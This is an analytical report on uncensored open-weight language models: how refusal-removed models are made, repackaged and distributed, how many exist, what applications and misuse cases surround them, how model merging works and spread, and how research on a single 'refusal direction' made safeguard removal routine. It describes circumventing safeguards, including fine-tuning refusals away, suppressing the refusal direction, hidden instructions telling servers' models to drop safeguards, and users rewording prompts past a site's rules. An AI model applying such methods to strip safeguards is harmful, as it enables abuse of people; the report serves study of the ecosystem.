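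Public dates can mislead about when a technique first appeared. kaiokendev's Hugging Face profile lists the three 8,192-token SuperHOT models as last updated on 1 July 2023, several days after TheBloke published models built with them. Anyone who took that for the release date would conclude that the models came out after their own derivatives. Someone who relied only on papers would first find bloc97's method in September, about two months after the Reddit post.

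Researchers could narrow the gap by interviewing participants or asking server owners for archives that members have agreed to share. They could then compare when techniques were first mentioned on Discord and elsewhere, using enough techniques to estimate the usual delay. The context-length case cannot provide that estimate, because it is easy to trace only through a paper that two of the people who posted the early ideas later wrote, citing their own posts. Techniques whose inventors never wrote them up may have taken much longer to become public.

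## How does a modified model get from its maker to its users, and what do they build with it?

Many people who use a modified model get it from somebody other than its maker. The maker typically publishes the modified weights on Hugging Face at full precision, and other people then publish smaller, quantized copies. Some models also enter registries such as Ollama's library, where programs can fetch them by name. Software developers build chatbots and other applications around models from these sources.

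Researchers have traced the path from maker to user mainly for uncensored models, which are easy to search for because their makers tend to indicate in the model's name that refusals have been removed. Other kinds of modified models may spread differently.

### Tracing the chain

The fullest account comes from 10a Labs, which searched Hugging Face for 43 terms closely tied to refusal removal and 12 more ambiguous ones, some of them in Chinese and Japanese. It also collected everything 15 known prolific producers had published. Together, these produced 17,727 candidate repositories.

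OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the candidates. A repository counted as an original if somebody had intentionally altered the model's safety behaviour, and as a copy if it mainly held an existing uncensored model in another format. GPT-5 rejected 5,367 candidates (30%) as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360 repositories comprised 3,471 originals, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets that it classed as malicious.

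GPT-5 judged each candidate once, and nobody compared its answers with a person's, so the number of mistakes is unknown. Confusing originals with copies would matter most, because each such mistake makes one total too high and the other too low. If 300 of the supposed originals were really copies, there would be 2.7 copies per original instead of 2.4. The search included everything from the 15 prolific producers but only what matched a search term from everybody else, so production may be less concentrated than it looks.

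### Producers and redistributors

Even so, production is scattered. Most producers (61%) made only one uncensored model, and together they contributed less than a fifth of the originals. The 22 most prolific accounts made 31%.

Repackaging is far more concentrated. Three accounts published 52% of the copies. The people behind the largest account describe themselves as a team, and the owner of the third-largest claims to belong to it, so one group may have published 40% of all copies. The group converts models with partly automated software and takes requests on a public page with about 3,000 discussions, so users have some say in which models reach home computers.

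10a Labs saw no sign that producers and redistributors coordinate. They have little need to, since anyone can download a public model and convert it. Only about 250 accounts do both.

The number of copies per original varies widely around the average of 2.4. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, more than nine each. Without that producer, the average falls to about 1.9. Many originals presumably have no copies and would disappear if their makers deleted them.

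It is less clear whether the big redistributors seek out uncensored models or convert almost anything. According to 10a Labs, uncensored models make up 80% of the largest account's output, 74% of the second's and 6% of the third's. But 10a Labs also reports that the third account has more than 26,000 models, so its 364 uncensored copies would be only 1.4% of the total. The other two percentages may be too high for the same reason.

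*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found a similar concentration six months earlier with a simpler method. Sokhansanj searched names, tags and model cards for words such as "uncensored" and "roleplay" and kept the models that generate text, which left 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. The 20 accounts with the most downloads hosted 54% of the repositories and received 86% of the recorded downloads. The top five accounts received 61% of the downloads. The abstract mistakenly attributes that 61% to the top 5% of accounts, which would be about 65 accounts. 10a Labs repeat the mistake and also misreport the 61% as a share of models.

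Redistributors matter just as much for ordinary models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that three accounts that repackage models received more than 22% of the past year's downloads of new models across the Hub: lmstudio-community, mlx-community (which converts models for Apple computers) and comfy (which prepares them for an image-generation program). Among the most popular models, the share of downloads going to quantized versions rose from almost nothing in 2022 to 12% in 2025. mlx-community also published 218 of the uncensored copies in the 10a Labs survey, so uncensored models depend partly on accounts whose main work is making large models run on small machines.

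10a Labs call redistribution the narrowest point in the chain. This is true by number of accounts, but the skill is not scarce. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* lists several free conversion tools, including a service on Hugging Face itself. If the largest group stopped redistributing models, others could take over, though perhaps more slowly and for fewer models.

Copies also exist on other sites. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* searched five other hosting platforms for the uncensored models it had identified and found 3,826 of them, a third of the total, on at least one. Most were on OpenCSG and ModelScope, which are both Chinese.

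### How many uncensored models are there?

Published counts range from about 6,000 to more than 15,000, mostly because they cover different sets of models. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026) reports over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024, but includes only models that Hugging Face lists as abliterated, which leaves out those whose makers removed the refusals by fine-tuning. The highest count comes from an online catalogue that had more than 15,000 entries in September 2026. Its operators call them all abliterated, but the entries include fine-tuned models and repackaged copies.

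The figure in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* is an estimate, because model cards often leave out whether a model still refuses harmful requests. The researchers mapped which of their candidate models were derived from which others, and which of 1,309 datasets their makers had trained them on. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as having safeguards, then trained a neural network to infer the status of the rest from these links. For example, a model fine-tuned on a collection of toxic text is probably uncensored even if its card never mentions refusals. The network flagged 11,598 models. The researchers tested 84 of them, which answered 69% of harmful requests on average, compared with 23% for 22 models with safeguards.

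However, they counted any model without proper safeguards as uncensored, whether or not anyone had removed them. Seven of the ten most downloaded models on their list are original releases by the French company Mistral or by EleutherAI, including three versions of GPT-Neo, rather than hobbyists' modifications. The ten models account for nearly half of the list's downloads, so its download figures are a poor guide to the popularity of modified models.

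| Count | Source and date | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Over 6,000 | NPR, May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated |
| 8,608 | Sokhansanj, September 2025 | Repositories that match words such as "uncensored" or "roleplay", including copies |
| 11,598 | *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, July 2025 | Models that software judged to lack safeguards, including some that nobody modified; about 75% are compressed copies |
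| 12,360 | 10a Labs, March 2026 | Originals, copies, merges and 178 datasets |
| Over 15,000 | Online catalogue, September 2026 | Models without refusals, by any method, including copies |

The three research counts agree more closely when copies are excluded. 10a Labs counted 3,471 originals, or 4,018 with merges. Excluding compressed models from the count in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* leaves about 2,950. Excluding GGUF repositories from Sokhansanj's count leaves about 4,000, some of which must be copies in other formats. The agreement is partly luck, because the periods and definitions differ. Still, it suggests that people had made a few thousand distinct uncensored models by early 2026, not ten thousand or more.

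The catalogue's higher figure is not very surprising either. In early 2026, Hugging Face was gaining between 879 and 1,077 uncensored repositories a month, including copies. Six more months at that pace would have brought the 10a Labs total to about 18,000, which would still be well under 1% of the models on Hugging Face.

### Why downloads are not users

Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for the whole collection, with figures missing for 837 repositories. That is slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Neither number measures how many people used the models.

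Hugging Face does not publish how many different people download a model. Someone who runs a model on a rented cloud computer may download it again every time a new machine starts. Programs also download models automatically. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the example of OPT-125M, an old and very small model that still gets downloads because vLLM, a program for running models on servers, loads it during automated tests.

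That study used internal records, which count each user at most once per model per day. Its main analysis also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because so many of those come from forgotten software. Even with these corrections, a person who downloads the same model on 20 different days counts 20 times. The researchers therefore treat downloads as a sign of relative attention and warn against reading them as deployments. The public figures that Sokhansanj used are even less precise.

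Download counts can also far understate how many people use a model. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* describes an erotic role-play website with more than 14,000 active users, according to statistics on its Discord server. The site ran two uncensored models, using quantized copies made by a redistributor, and gave them new names that hid their origin. A site like this might download each file once and then serve thousands of people from it.

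Sokhansanj considers hosting of uncensored models rare, because only one of 529 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to hosted models, was uncensored. But a website that runs its own copy of such a model would not show up on OpenRouter. Hugging Face's figures also leave out downloads from Ollama's library.

Breaking the totals down by type introduces further errors. Sokhansanj attributes about 10% of downloads to quantized repositories but 21.5% to the single account that tops the 10a Labs list of redistributors. That account mainly publishes quantized copies, so the two figures are unlikely to both be right. Because metadata was missing, Sokhansanj had to exclude a third of the repositories from the quantization analysis and guess from labels for the rest, which probably explains the discrepancy.

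### What developers build

To find applications, 10a Labs searched GitHub for 59 model names, 37 phrases that describe such software and 21 topic tags, and also searched in Chinese and Japanese. It kept 1,643 of the 44,705 candidate repositories.

General-purpose chatbots made up 37% of these projects. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs each made up 16%, and 92 projects were for erotic role-play or storytelling. Across several of these types, 110 projects mention the messaging service Telegram, where people who would not know how to install a model can use one through a bot.

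Most projects have fewer stars than the already low average of seven. The 109 built on one producer's models have 37% of all the stars, and the others average fewer than five each. A different family of models appears in 30% of the applications. 10a Labs attribute this mainly to Ollama, whose library offers the family ready to install. Their search method may also have raised the share, because searching for known model names finds applications of well-known models more easily.

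The 25% they classed as explicitly malicious are applications designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* offers a rough check on that figure. Two security professionals spent seven days reviewing 1,045 GitHub repositories by hand and found 229 applications that used uncensored models. They judged 14 of these (6%) malicious, all of them for erotic role-play or storytelling rather than hacking.

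The two percentages are not strictly comparable. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* defines "uncensored" broadly enough to include applications of ordinary models, which lowers the malicious share, and its data end eight months earlier. But a fourfold gap between people's judgement and a language model's is a good reason not to rely on the 25% until somebody has checked a sample of the cases behind it.

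### Did Ollama cause the growth?

New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, months before Heretic appeared, and 10a Labs links this to the maturing of Ollama. Of the applications, 43% mention Ollama in their documentation, and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

The order of events rules out Heretic as the trigger, but it doesn't show that Ollama was the cause. 10a Labs gives no measure of Ollama's maturity and no date when it changed, so anything else that improved around mid-2025 would fit equally well. Small models were getting better, and coding assistants had made it quicker to write and publish all kinds of software. Developers also delete old projects, which makes earlier months look quieter than they were. As for the 43%, a mention of Ollama shows that an application works with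 it, but the developer might have built the same thing without it.

One other set of measurements fits the explanation poorly. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year for publicly reachable computers running Ollama. They found 10,473 on 14 February 2025 and 16,821 at the peak in late April. By July, when the number of applications began to climb faster, the count had fallen to about 11,500, and it didn't start to recover until the last quarter.

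By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so the scans mostly found servers that somebody had opened to outside connections, often by accident. Private use could have grown all summer without appearing in the scans, so they neither support nor refute 10a Labs' explanation.

A comparison with GitHub projects that use Ollama with ordinary models would be more informative. If the number of those projects grew just as fast, the rise would reflect the general popularity of local AI and have little to do with the uncensored models' lack of refusals. Researchers could also check whether the number of applications using an uncensored model grows after Ollama adds it to its library, compared with similar models that Ollama leaves out.

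### From availability to use and harm

Counts of models and copies show that people can find an uncensored model in a convenient format, but not that anyone runs it. An application on GitHub shows that at least one developer took an interest.

Evidence of use is scarce because the models run on private computers, where, as NPR points out, their developers cannot see what people ask. The exposed Ollama servers provide some evidence. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (2026), a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, recorded 175,108 of them over 293 days. At least 201, or about one in 870, had standing instructions for the model to drop its safeguards. The true number is higher, since the researchers could read only some of the instructions. But such instructions also work on unmodified models, so the count doesn't measure how many servers held uncensored weights.

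The ten models that Xu and colleagues saw most often were all ordinary. The most common was only 271 MB, too small to be much use for demanding tasks. Uncensored models seem to be a minority on servers of this kind, though the same may not be true of the models people run at home.

Commercial services leave more evidence. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* examined 188 web applications that advertised uncensored AI and tried to identify the models behind them from settings pages, user discussions and network traffic. It confirmed uncensored models in 52. Of these, 37 offered erotic role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. The sample favored role-play because two of the seven directories searched list only sexual chatbots. About 70% of the 52 sold credits or subscriptions. On the Discord server of the site with 14,000 users, 183 accounts reported paying, which is stronger evidence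 of use than any download count.

Commercial models also return to the hobbyist community. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known community producer and now sells access to it. Community redistributors have since published 73 copies of the model.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* examines criminal use through 16,106 listings from three underground forums, 32 of which involved uncensored models. Twenty of those promoted applications, and in the other twelve experienced users explained how to build a private alternative to a paid criminal service. The listings show interest among people who probably mean harm, but not whether any buyer went on to defraud someone. Sellers on these forums also have a strong incentive to exaggerate what their products can do.

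The cases in NPR's report have similar limits. Someone in a chat room of Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives. On a cybercrime forum, one user recommended Heretic to another who wanted AI to make scam calls. NPR calls the evidence anecdotal. Neither case includes a completed crime or shows that the person learned anything from the model that they couldn't have found elsewhere.

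The most concrete evidence of abuse comes from the role-play site with 14,000 users. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* recounts a report by the news outlet 404 Media on hacked data from the site, which included prompts describing child sexual abuse. The site's rules forbid such prompts and its operators have begun to delete them, but some users have reworded theirs to get around the rules. The site also sells access to GPT-4 and other models with safeguards, so it is unclear how much of the abuse depended on uncensored models.

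## What is model merging, how did it spread, and does it work?

Merging is the cheapest way to make a new model because it needs no training data or expensive hardware. By early 2024, hobbyists' merges dominated the top of the best-known ranking of open-weight language models, although many of their scores were probably too high.

### Why two models can be averaged

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks normally produces a network that works badly. Each hidden layer consists of units that each compute one number. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with the weights leading into and out of them, doesn't change the network's answers. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that a layer of *n* units therefore has *n*! equivalent orderings. Two networks trained from scratch will almost certainly end up with different orderings,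 so averaging them combines units that compute unrelated things.

Two people who fine-tune the same base model start with identical units in the same positions, and the units stay there because fine-tuning changes the weights only a little. Researchers often picture the possible sets of weights as a landscape, where each point is one set and its height is the model's error. Models fine-tuned from the same base usually lie in the same valley, and the error stays low along the straight line between them, including at the midpoint, which is the average of the two models.

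Song and Zheng also limit how much worse the average can be than its parents. If the two models are a distance *d* apart and *K* measures how sharply the error surface can curve, the average's error exceeds the mean error of its parents by at most (*K*/8) × *d*². Halving the distance cuts this maximum increase to a quarter, so lightly fine-tuned models are safer to merge than heavily retrained ones.

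Fine-tunes of the same base model do not always merge well. *Model Merging* (2026), a thesis, cites evidence that they merge much better when they were trained on material the base model already handled well. This suggests that merging works better for strengthening a base model's existing abilities than for adding new ones.

### Task arithmetic, SLERP and TIES

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the task vector, the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base. If θ₀ stands for the base model's weights and θ₁ for those of a fine-tuned version, the task vector is τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀. To merge several fine-tunes, task arithmetic adds up their task vectors, multiplies the total by a scale λ and adds the result to the base:

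θ_merged = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

In tests on image classifiers, adding two task vectors produced a single model with 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models, and adding eight produced one with 91.2% of the accuracy of eight. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

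They also found 427 compatible models by other people on Hugging Face and added the most helpful to their own fine-tunes for four language tests. The average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6, a small gain given how many models they had to choose from.

SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, comes from computer animation, where it makes objects rotate smoothly. It moves from one model to the other along a curve instead of a straight line:

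θ_merged = [sin((1 − *t*)Ω) / sin Ω] θ₁ + [sin(*t*Ω) / sin Ω] θ₂

Here Ω is the angle between the two sets of weights, and *t* sets the mixture, from 0 (only the first model) to 1 (only the second). In a plain average, weights that point in different directions partly cancel, so the result is slightly too small overall, and SLERP corrects for this.

The correction rarely matters much, because fine-tunes of one base point in nearly the same direction, so Ω is close to zero and the formula gives almost the same result as an ordinary weighted average. In *Arcee's MergeKit*, Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024) merged a medical version of Llama 2 with Meta's chat version by both methods. The two merges' scores differed by at most half a percentage point on each of six tests. The formula also takes only two models at a time, so people who wanted to combine more than two often merged the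 merges.

TIES tries to stop task vectors from interfering with each other. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, found that a model performed about as well with only the largest 20% of its fine-tuning changes as with all of them. The remaining changes do little for their own model but can dilute important changes in another. Different models may also push the same weight in opposite directions. TIES deals with these problems in three steps:

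1. In each task vector, keep the largest changes and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes from all the models and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the changes that have the same sign as the total, ignoring zeros. Multiply by λ and add the result to the base.

A related method, DARE, deletes a random share of each task vector and scales up the rest to compensate. People often combine it with TIES.

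### An example with two weights

Suppose a base model has only two weights, (1.0, 1.0). Fine-tuning produces model A, with weights (1.4, 0.8), and model B, with weights (0.9, 1.5). The task vectors are (0.4, −0.2) for A and (−0.1, 0.5) for B.

Task arithmetic with a scale of 1 adds the changes to get (0.3, 0.3), so the merged model is (1.3, 1.3). TIES, with the same scale and no trimming, treats each weight separately. For the first weight, the changes are 0.4 and −0.1. Their total is positive, so TIES drops −0.1 and keeps 0.4. For the second weight, it drops −0.2 and keeps 0.5. The merged model is (1.4, 1.5).

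| Method | Merged weights | Distance from base |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of A and B | (1.15, 1.15) | 0.21 |
| SLERP, halfway | (1.19, 1.19) | 0.27 |
| Task arithmetic, scale 1 | (1.3, 1.3) | 0.42 |
| TIES, scale 1, no trimming | (1.4, 1.5) | 0.64 |

In task arithmetic, opposing changes offset each other, whereas TIES drops the smaller change and keeps the larger one in full. Each weight therefore takes its value from the model that changed it most. This helps if the smaller change was unimportant, but size is only a rough guide to importance. If A's skill depended on lowering the second weight, the merged model loses part of that skill.

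TIES also moves the model 50% farther from the base than task arithmetic does. In Yadav and colleagues' own tests on one language model, it still performed better, averaging 76.9% to task arithmetic's 73.3%. Separate specialist models averaged 88.8%, however, so merging saved storage but considerably reduced accuracy.

### Stacking layers

In layer stacking, the maker copies some layers from one model and some from another and stacks them into a deeper model, without blending any weights. Hobbyists call the result a frankenmerge. One well-known example, Goliath-120b, has about 120 billion weights and consists of layers from two 70-billion-weight Llama models.

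It is surprising that stacking works, because a layer may receive activations from a layer it wasn't connected to in training, and no theory like the shared valley explains why the result should make sense. In *model merging*, a newsletter article written with Nathan Lambert in early 2024, Morrison describes a stack from August 2023. Meta had not released its 34-billion-weight Llama 2, so a hobbyist assembled a model with 22 billion weights to fill the gap in Meta's range. It was not very good until someone fine-tuned it.

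Companies have used stacking in the same way, as a first step before more training. Goddard and colleagues give SOLAR-10.7B and Yi-9B as examples. A stack also needs more memory than either of the models it combines, a serious drawback for someone with a single graphics card.

*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) considers stacking layers from two 32-layer models in a merged model with 60 places. Each place can hold any of the 64 layers or stay empty, which gives 65^60 combinations, or roughly 10^109. Yet the paper found that almost everyone was using much the same recipe.

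### From image models to MergeKit

Merging became popular among people who used AI to make images. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, came out in August 2022, and by September someone had posted a merging script on GitHub. Hobbyists were fine-tuning the model for particular styles, especially anime, and found that a blend of two versions could produce images that neither could make alone. The most popular web interface for Stable Diffusion added a merging page, shown in *ScoreFusion* (2024), which let people merge models without writing code. Akiba and colleagues report that enthusiasts' merges were for a time the most popular Stable Diffusion models.

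Morrison and Lambert quote a Reddit user who thought that some merges were still useful but that nobody could tell 90% of merges apart. The user explained why there were so many: "People do model merges because it's easy."

Merging spread to language models in 2023, helped by MergeKit, a free program by Charles Goddard that the company Arcee now maintains. A MergeKit user writes a short text file, called a recipe, that names the models, the method and its settings. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), the program then loads the models, matches their weights by name, applies the chosen method and saves a new model that ordinary software can run. MergeKit loads only the weights it needs at each moment, so it works on a laptop without a graphics card.

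The recipes probably helped merging spread as much as the program did. Anyone could copy a recipe, change one part and publish the result the same day, and a recipe on a model card also documents how the model was made. By 2024, people had used MergeKit to make thousands of models, according to Goddard and colleagues.

Tutorials also helped model merging spread. Labonne's popular guide, translated into Chinese as *LLM 模型融合实践指南*, takes readers through four methods and a sample merge called Marcoro14-7B-slerp. In early January 2024, that merge was the best model of its size on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

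### Trouble on the leaderboard

The Open LLM Leaderboard was Hugging Face's public ranking of open-weight language models. Hugging Face ran a standard set of tests from EleutherAI on spare computers and published the scores, as its *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains. Because the tests were public, a model trained on the questions could score well without being more capable, a problem researchers call contamination.

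By December 2023, merges were crowding out other models on the leaderboard. In a discussion titled *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models*, a developer who trained models instead of merging them complained that somebody would soon merge any good fine-tune into a model that outscored it. Others noticed that merges with 7 billion weights were outscoring models several times their size. One regular tester thought an unmerged model that scored 66.7 was about as good in use as merges that scored around 76.

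*The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, a discussion on the leaderboard's pages, traces many of the high scores to one suspect ancestor, Marcoroni-7B-v3. Marcoroni's own ancestors included a model whose later version Hugging Face had flagged as contaminated. Its maker deleted Marcoroni, but others had already used it in many merges, and their descendants stayed on the leaderboard. These included Marcoro14-7B-slerp, the sample from Labonne's guide, and NeuralBeagle14-7B, which Morrison and Lambert had called a breakthrough.

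Labonne said he was embarrassed to have accidentally spread contaminated models, and agreed that all of them should be flagged. But nobody in the discussion proved that Marcoroni was contaminated, and one participant called the affair a witch hunt. The evidence against a different family was stronger, because the maker of one ancestor, Turdus, had admitted the contamination. *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models* reports that every 7-billion-weight model then ranked above NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated.

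Even without contamination, some scores may have been too high because people made hundreds of merges and kept those that scored best. *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging* describes a program by Labonne that picked two models at random from the top 20, merged them and tested the result. If 1,000 merges were equally good and chance moved their scores by about half a point either way, the luckiest would score roughly 1.6 points above the average, and merging the winners would repeat the process. Luck could explain a lead of a point or two, but it could hardly explain a lead of nine.

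The episode also shows how merging can spread any property of a model. The people who used Marcoroni did not know what it contained, and deleting it did not change the models already built from it. A hidden flaw or an altered safety behaviour could spread in the same way, though merging might weaken it.

### What Hugging Face did about it

Hugging Face declined to create a separate leaderboard because some merges were good. In December 2023 it introduced a "merge" tag, and later hid tagged models from the default view. gate369 objected in *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults* that this put merges in the same category as deleted and flagged models. A staff member replied that the history of merges of merges of deleted models was almost impossible to reconstruct. She added that after several rounds of merging and fine-tuning, good test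 results often failed to carry over to actual use.

The tag relied on makers to declare merges honestly. In *Flagging models with incorrect tags*, a volunteer listed models with an undeclared merge somewhere in their ancestry, and staff flagged them. Some ordinary fine-tunes were flagged by mistake, and at first there was no way to remove the flags. The volunteer also noticed that some makers had stopped saying how they built their models. Hugging Face began to require a model card of a minimum length, but could not force anyone to name a model's parents.

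In 2024 it replaced the tests with harder ones. According to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a news report on the change, some models moved up or down by as many as 59 places. The new tests removed any advantage from the old answers, but they didn't ensure that merges were labeled. Late that year, a user complained in *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard* that undeclared merges were appearing again.

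### Who merges models now

Recent counts of hobbyists' merges are scarce. When merging was most popular, some individuals made merges in bulk. The account that published *TheTop 7B DPO S2 v0.2* had a collection of 1,292 experimental merges by May 2024. The 10a Labs survey of uncensored models found about one merge for every six originals up to March 2026, so merging is still common in that part of the community, though far from the main technique. The ratio may differ for other kinds of modified model.

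Merged language models often become more popular on Hugging Face than their parent models, according to research cited in *Model Merging*, a December 2025 conference tutorial by Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone. MergeKit became valuable enough for Arcee to restrict its licence in January 2025. Arcee returned to an open-source licence that October after deciding that the restrictions slowed adoption more than they helped the business, according to *Model merging*, a glossary entry by the software company Klu.

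Laboratories now merge models routinely. Raffel and colleagues cite Command A, for which Cohere merged models that specialised in different tasks and languages. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a model for office work, released in September, whose developers averaged two versions with a common ancestor. Their software first checked that corresponding parts of the two versions matched, and cancelled the merge if they did not.

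Many developers also average snapshots from a single training run. Scores vary from one snapshot to the next, and averaging several reduces the random effects of the most recent training data. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) reports that this made an image generator more stable across different tests. But *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports testing 22 such averages and still choosing an unmerged snapshot as the main model.

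Laboratories use the same mathematics as hobbyists to merge models, but they know what went into each parent model and can test the result on unpublished questions, so they are much less likely to repeat the mistakes seen on the leaderboard.

### Does merging improve a model?

Most tests of merging use parent models that researchers have trained for clearly different tasks. Hobbyists, however, merge whatever models they find online, often knowing little about how they were made. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested this kind of merging in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. They used four base models, each with 3 to 8 billion weights, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen. For each, they downloaded 12 public fine-tunes, which ranged from medical and financial models to one for controlling a smart home.

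They then merged fine-tunes in random groups of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, with 15 groups of each size, and also merged all 12 together. They compared six methods on 16 benchmarks, mainly of knowledge and reasoning. One of the six, Subspace Boosting, is added to other methods, so it appears twice in the table. Each cell gives the share of merges that beat the base model, followed by the average change in accuracy in percentage points.

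| Method | 2 models | 4 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 49%, −0.02 | 88%, +0.50 | 100%, +1.02 |
| TIES | 78%, +0.11 | 85%, +0.14 | 75%, +0.13 |
| Model Stock | 53%, +0.02 | 77%, +0.06 | 100%, +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | 22%, −1.41 | 22%, −1.75 | 0%, −2.36 |
| Iso-C | 33%, −0.47 | 30%, −1.23 | 0%, −5.36 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | 23%, −4.52 | 58%, −2.55 | 100%, +1.07 |
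| TIES with Subspace Boosting | 72%, +0.06 | 84%, +0.22 | 100%, +0.36 |

Only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest of the six methods, produced gains that were both reliable and large enough to notice, though they were generally below 1%. It also needed several models to do so. When it merged only two, as a single SLERP merge does, it beat the base model about half the time. TIES beat the base more often with two models, but by only a tenth of a point.

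Still, averaging several fine-tunes surprisingly produced a model better than the base. Only a quarter of the individual fine-tunes beat their base model, and on average the fine-tunes were 1.1 points worse. They must have contained useful changes as well as harmful ones.

The way the task vectors were combined explains much of the result. What Hitit and colleagues call task arithmetic divides the sum of the task vectors by the number of models, which is MergeKit's default. In the example with two weights, this would give the plain average, (1.15, 1.15), instead of (1.3, 1.3). The task vectors of these fine-tunes were nearly at right angles to each other. If 12 such vectors have equal length, their average is about 29% as long as one of them, while their sum is about three and a half times as long. Averaging therefore keeps the merged model close to the base. When the researchers switched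 the division off, accuracy fell quickly as they raised the scale.

They suspect that TIES does poorly because it prevents this cancellation. Dropping the changes that disagree leaves large ones that all point the same way, even when the models have no skill in common. TIES did best when they reduced its scale to 0.1. At that setting, the merged model in the example would be (1.04, 1.05), barely different from the base, which accounts for the tiny gains.

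Beating the base model is also a weak test, because a hobbyist could test all 12 fine-tunes and use the best one. Hitit and colleagues report that, for three of the four base models, merging four or more fine-tunes with task arithmetic usually beat the best single fine-tune. But the scores they list for the best fine-tunes are too low. By their own figures, every base model had some individual fine-tunes that beat the listed score, and most of the Qwen ones did. The advantage of merging must therefore be smaller than they report, if there is one. For the larger Llama model, no merge of four or more models matched even the listed score.

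Merging works better when the parents have distinct skills. Hitit and colleagues merged three mathematics models with three medical ones, and the result did nearly as well in each subject as a merge of that subject's models alone. In the MergeKit test with the medical version of Llama 2, the plain average and the SLERP merge each beat both parents on all six benchmarks, while the TIES merge scored below one parent, the chat model, on two. Akiba and colleagues used an automatic search to combine Japanese-language and mathematics models. Their merged model, with 7 billion weights, outperformed some earlier Japanese models with 70 billion.

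Tam, Kant and colleagues (2024) compared eight merging methods in *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization*. They found that merging more models tended to worsen performance on the tasks the original models were trained for, but improve it on new combinations of those tasks.

### What the benchmarks leave out

None of the 16 benchmarks covers writing style or role-play, so a merge might write livelier dialogue than its parents, or stay in character longer, and still get the same score. Combining styles was the original purpose of merging. Tam and colleagues describe image-model users who merge a Lego model with a cute-cat model to get cats made of Lego, and anyone can judge the result by looking at it. Users can also change one number in a recipe to make the merge more like one parent or the other.

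Hobbyists' reports are mixed. The tester who distrusted the leaderboard scores named a merge as a personal favourite, but also found that models built to climb the rankings had become worse at telling stories. Labonne thought the suspect merges still seemed better than uncontaminated models. The popularity of merges on Hugging Face is consistent with people liking them, but a high place on the leaderboard would also have attracted downloads. Blind comparisons, in which people rate stories without knowing whether a merge or one of its parent models wrote them, would be better evidence.

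Hobbyists also choose parent models they like, try several mixtures and discard the failures, which takes little more than time and disk space. If half of all two-model merges beat the base model, somebody who makes ten will probably get at least a few that do. Those are hard to recognise, because the typical gain or loss is smaller than most people would notice in conversation.

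## How did refusal removal go from a research finding to a routine practice?

Users can tell within a few messages whether a model still refuses requests, whereas the gain from a merge is often too small to notice. Hobbyists began making uncensored models by fine-tuning in 2023. They adopted a faster method in spring 2024, after researchers worked out how models represent refusal internally. In November 2025, a free program automated the process.

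### Fine-tuning without refusals

The makers of the first uncensored models had no refusal behaviour to remove, because the original LLaMA had been through only the first stage of training and nobody had taught it to refuse. Hobbyists fine-tuned it to answer questions, often using collections of ChatGPT's answers. Those collections included refusals, and models trained on them learned to refuse too, so some hobbyists left the refusals out of the training data. From Llama 2 onwards, developers increasingly published chat models that already refused, and hobbyists had to train the behaviour away.

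The 10a Labs survey starts in January 2024, too late to cover this stage. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* goes back further and shows uncensored models multiplying from mid-2023. Sokhansanj links the first jump to the release of Llama 2 that July, and also to Qwen2, which came out a year later. The link to Llama 2 is plausible, but the article doesn't test it statistically.

Fine-tuning was already cheap. Sokhansanj cites one research team that removed most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. But a hobbyist had to find or prepare suitable data, know how to train a model, and repeat the work for each new release. Some people still prefer fine-tuning, and one producer in the 10a Labs survey has used it since January 2024.

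### A single direction

In April 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported in a blog post that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations, meaning a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the list of numbers at a given point in the model. When the researchers suppressed this pattern, models answered most of the harmful requests they would normally have declined. When the researchers added it, models refused harmless requests as well. Because the effect worked both ways, the pattern had to help cause refusals, not just accompany them. The result held for 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights.

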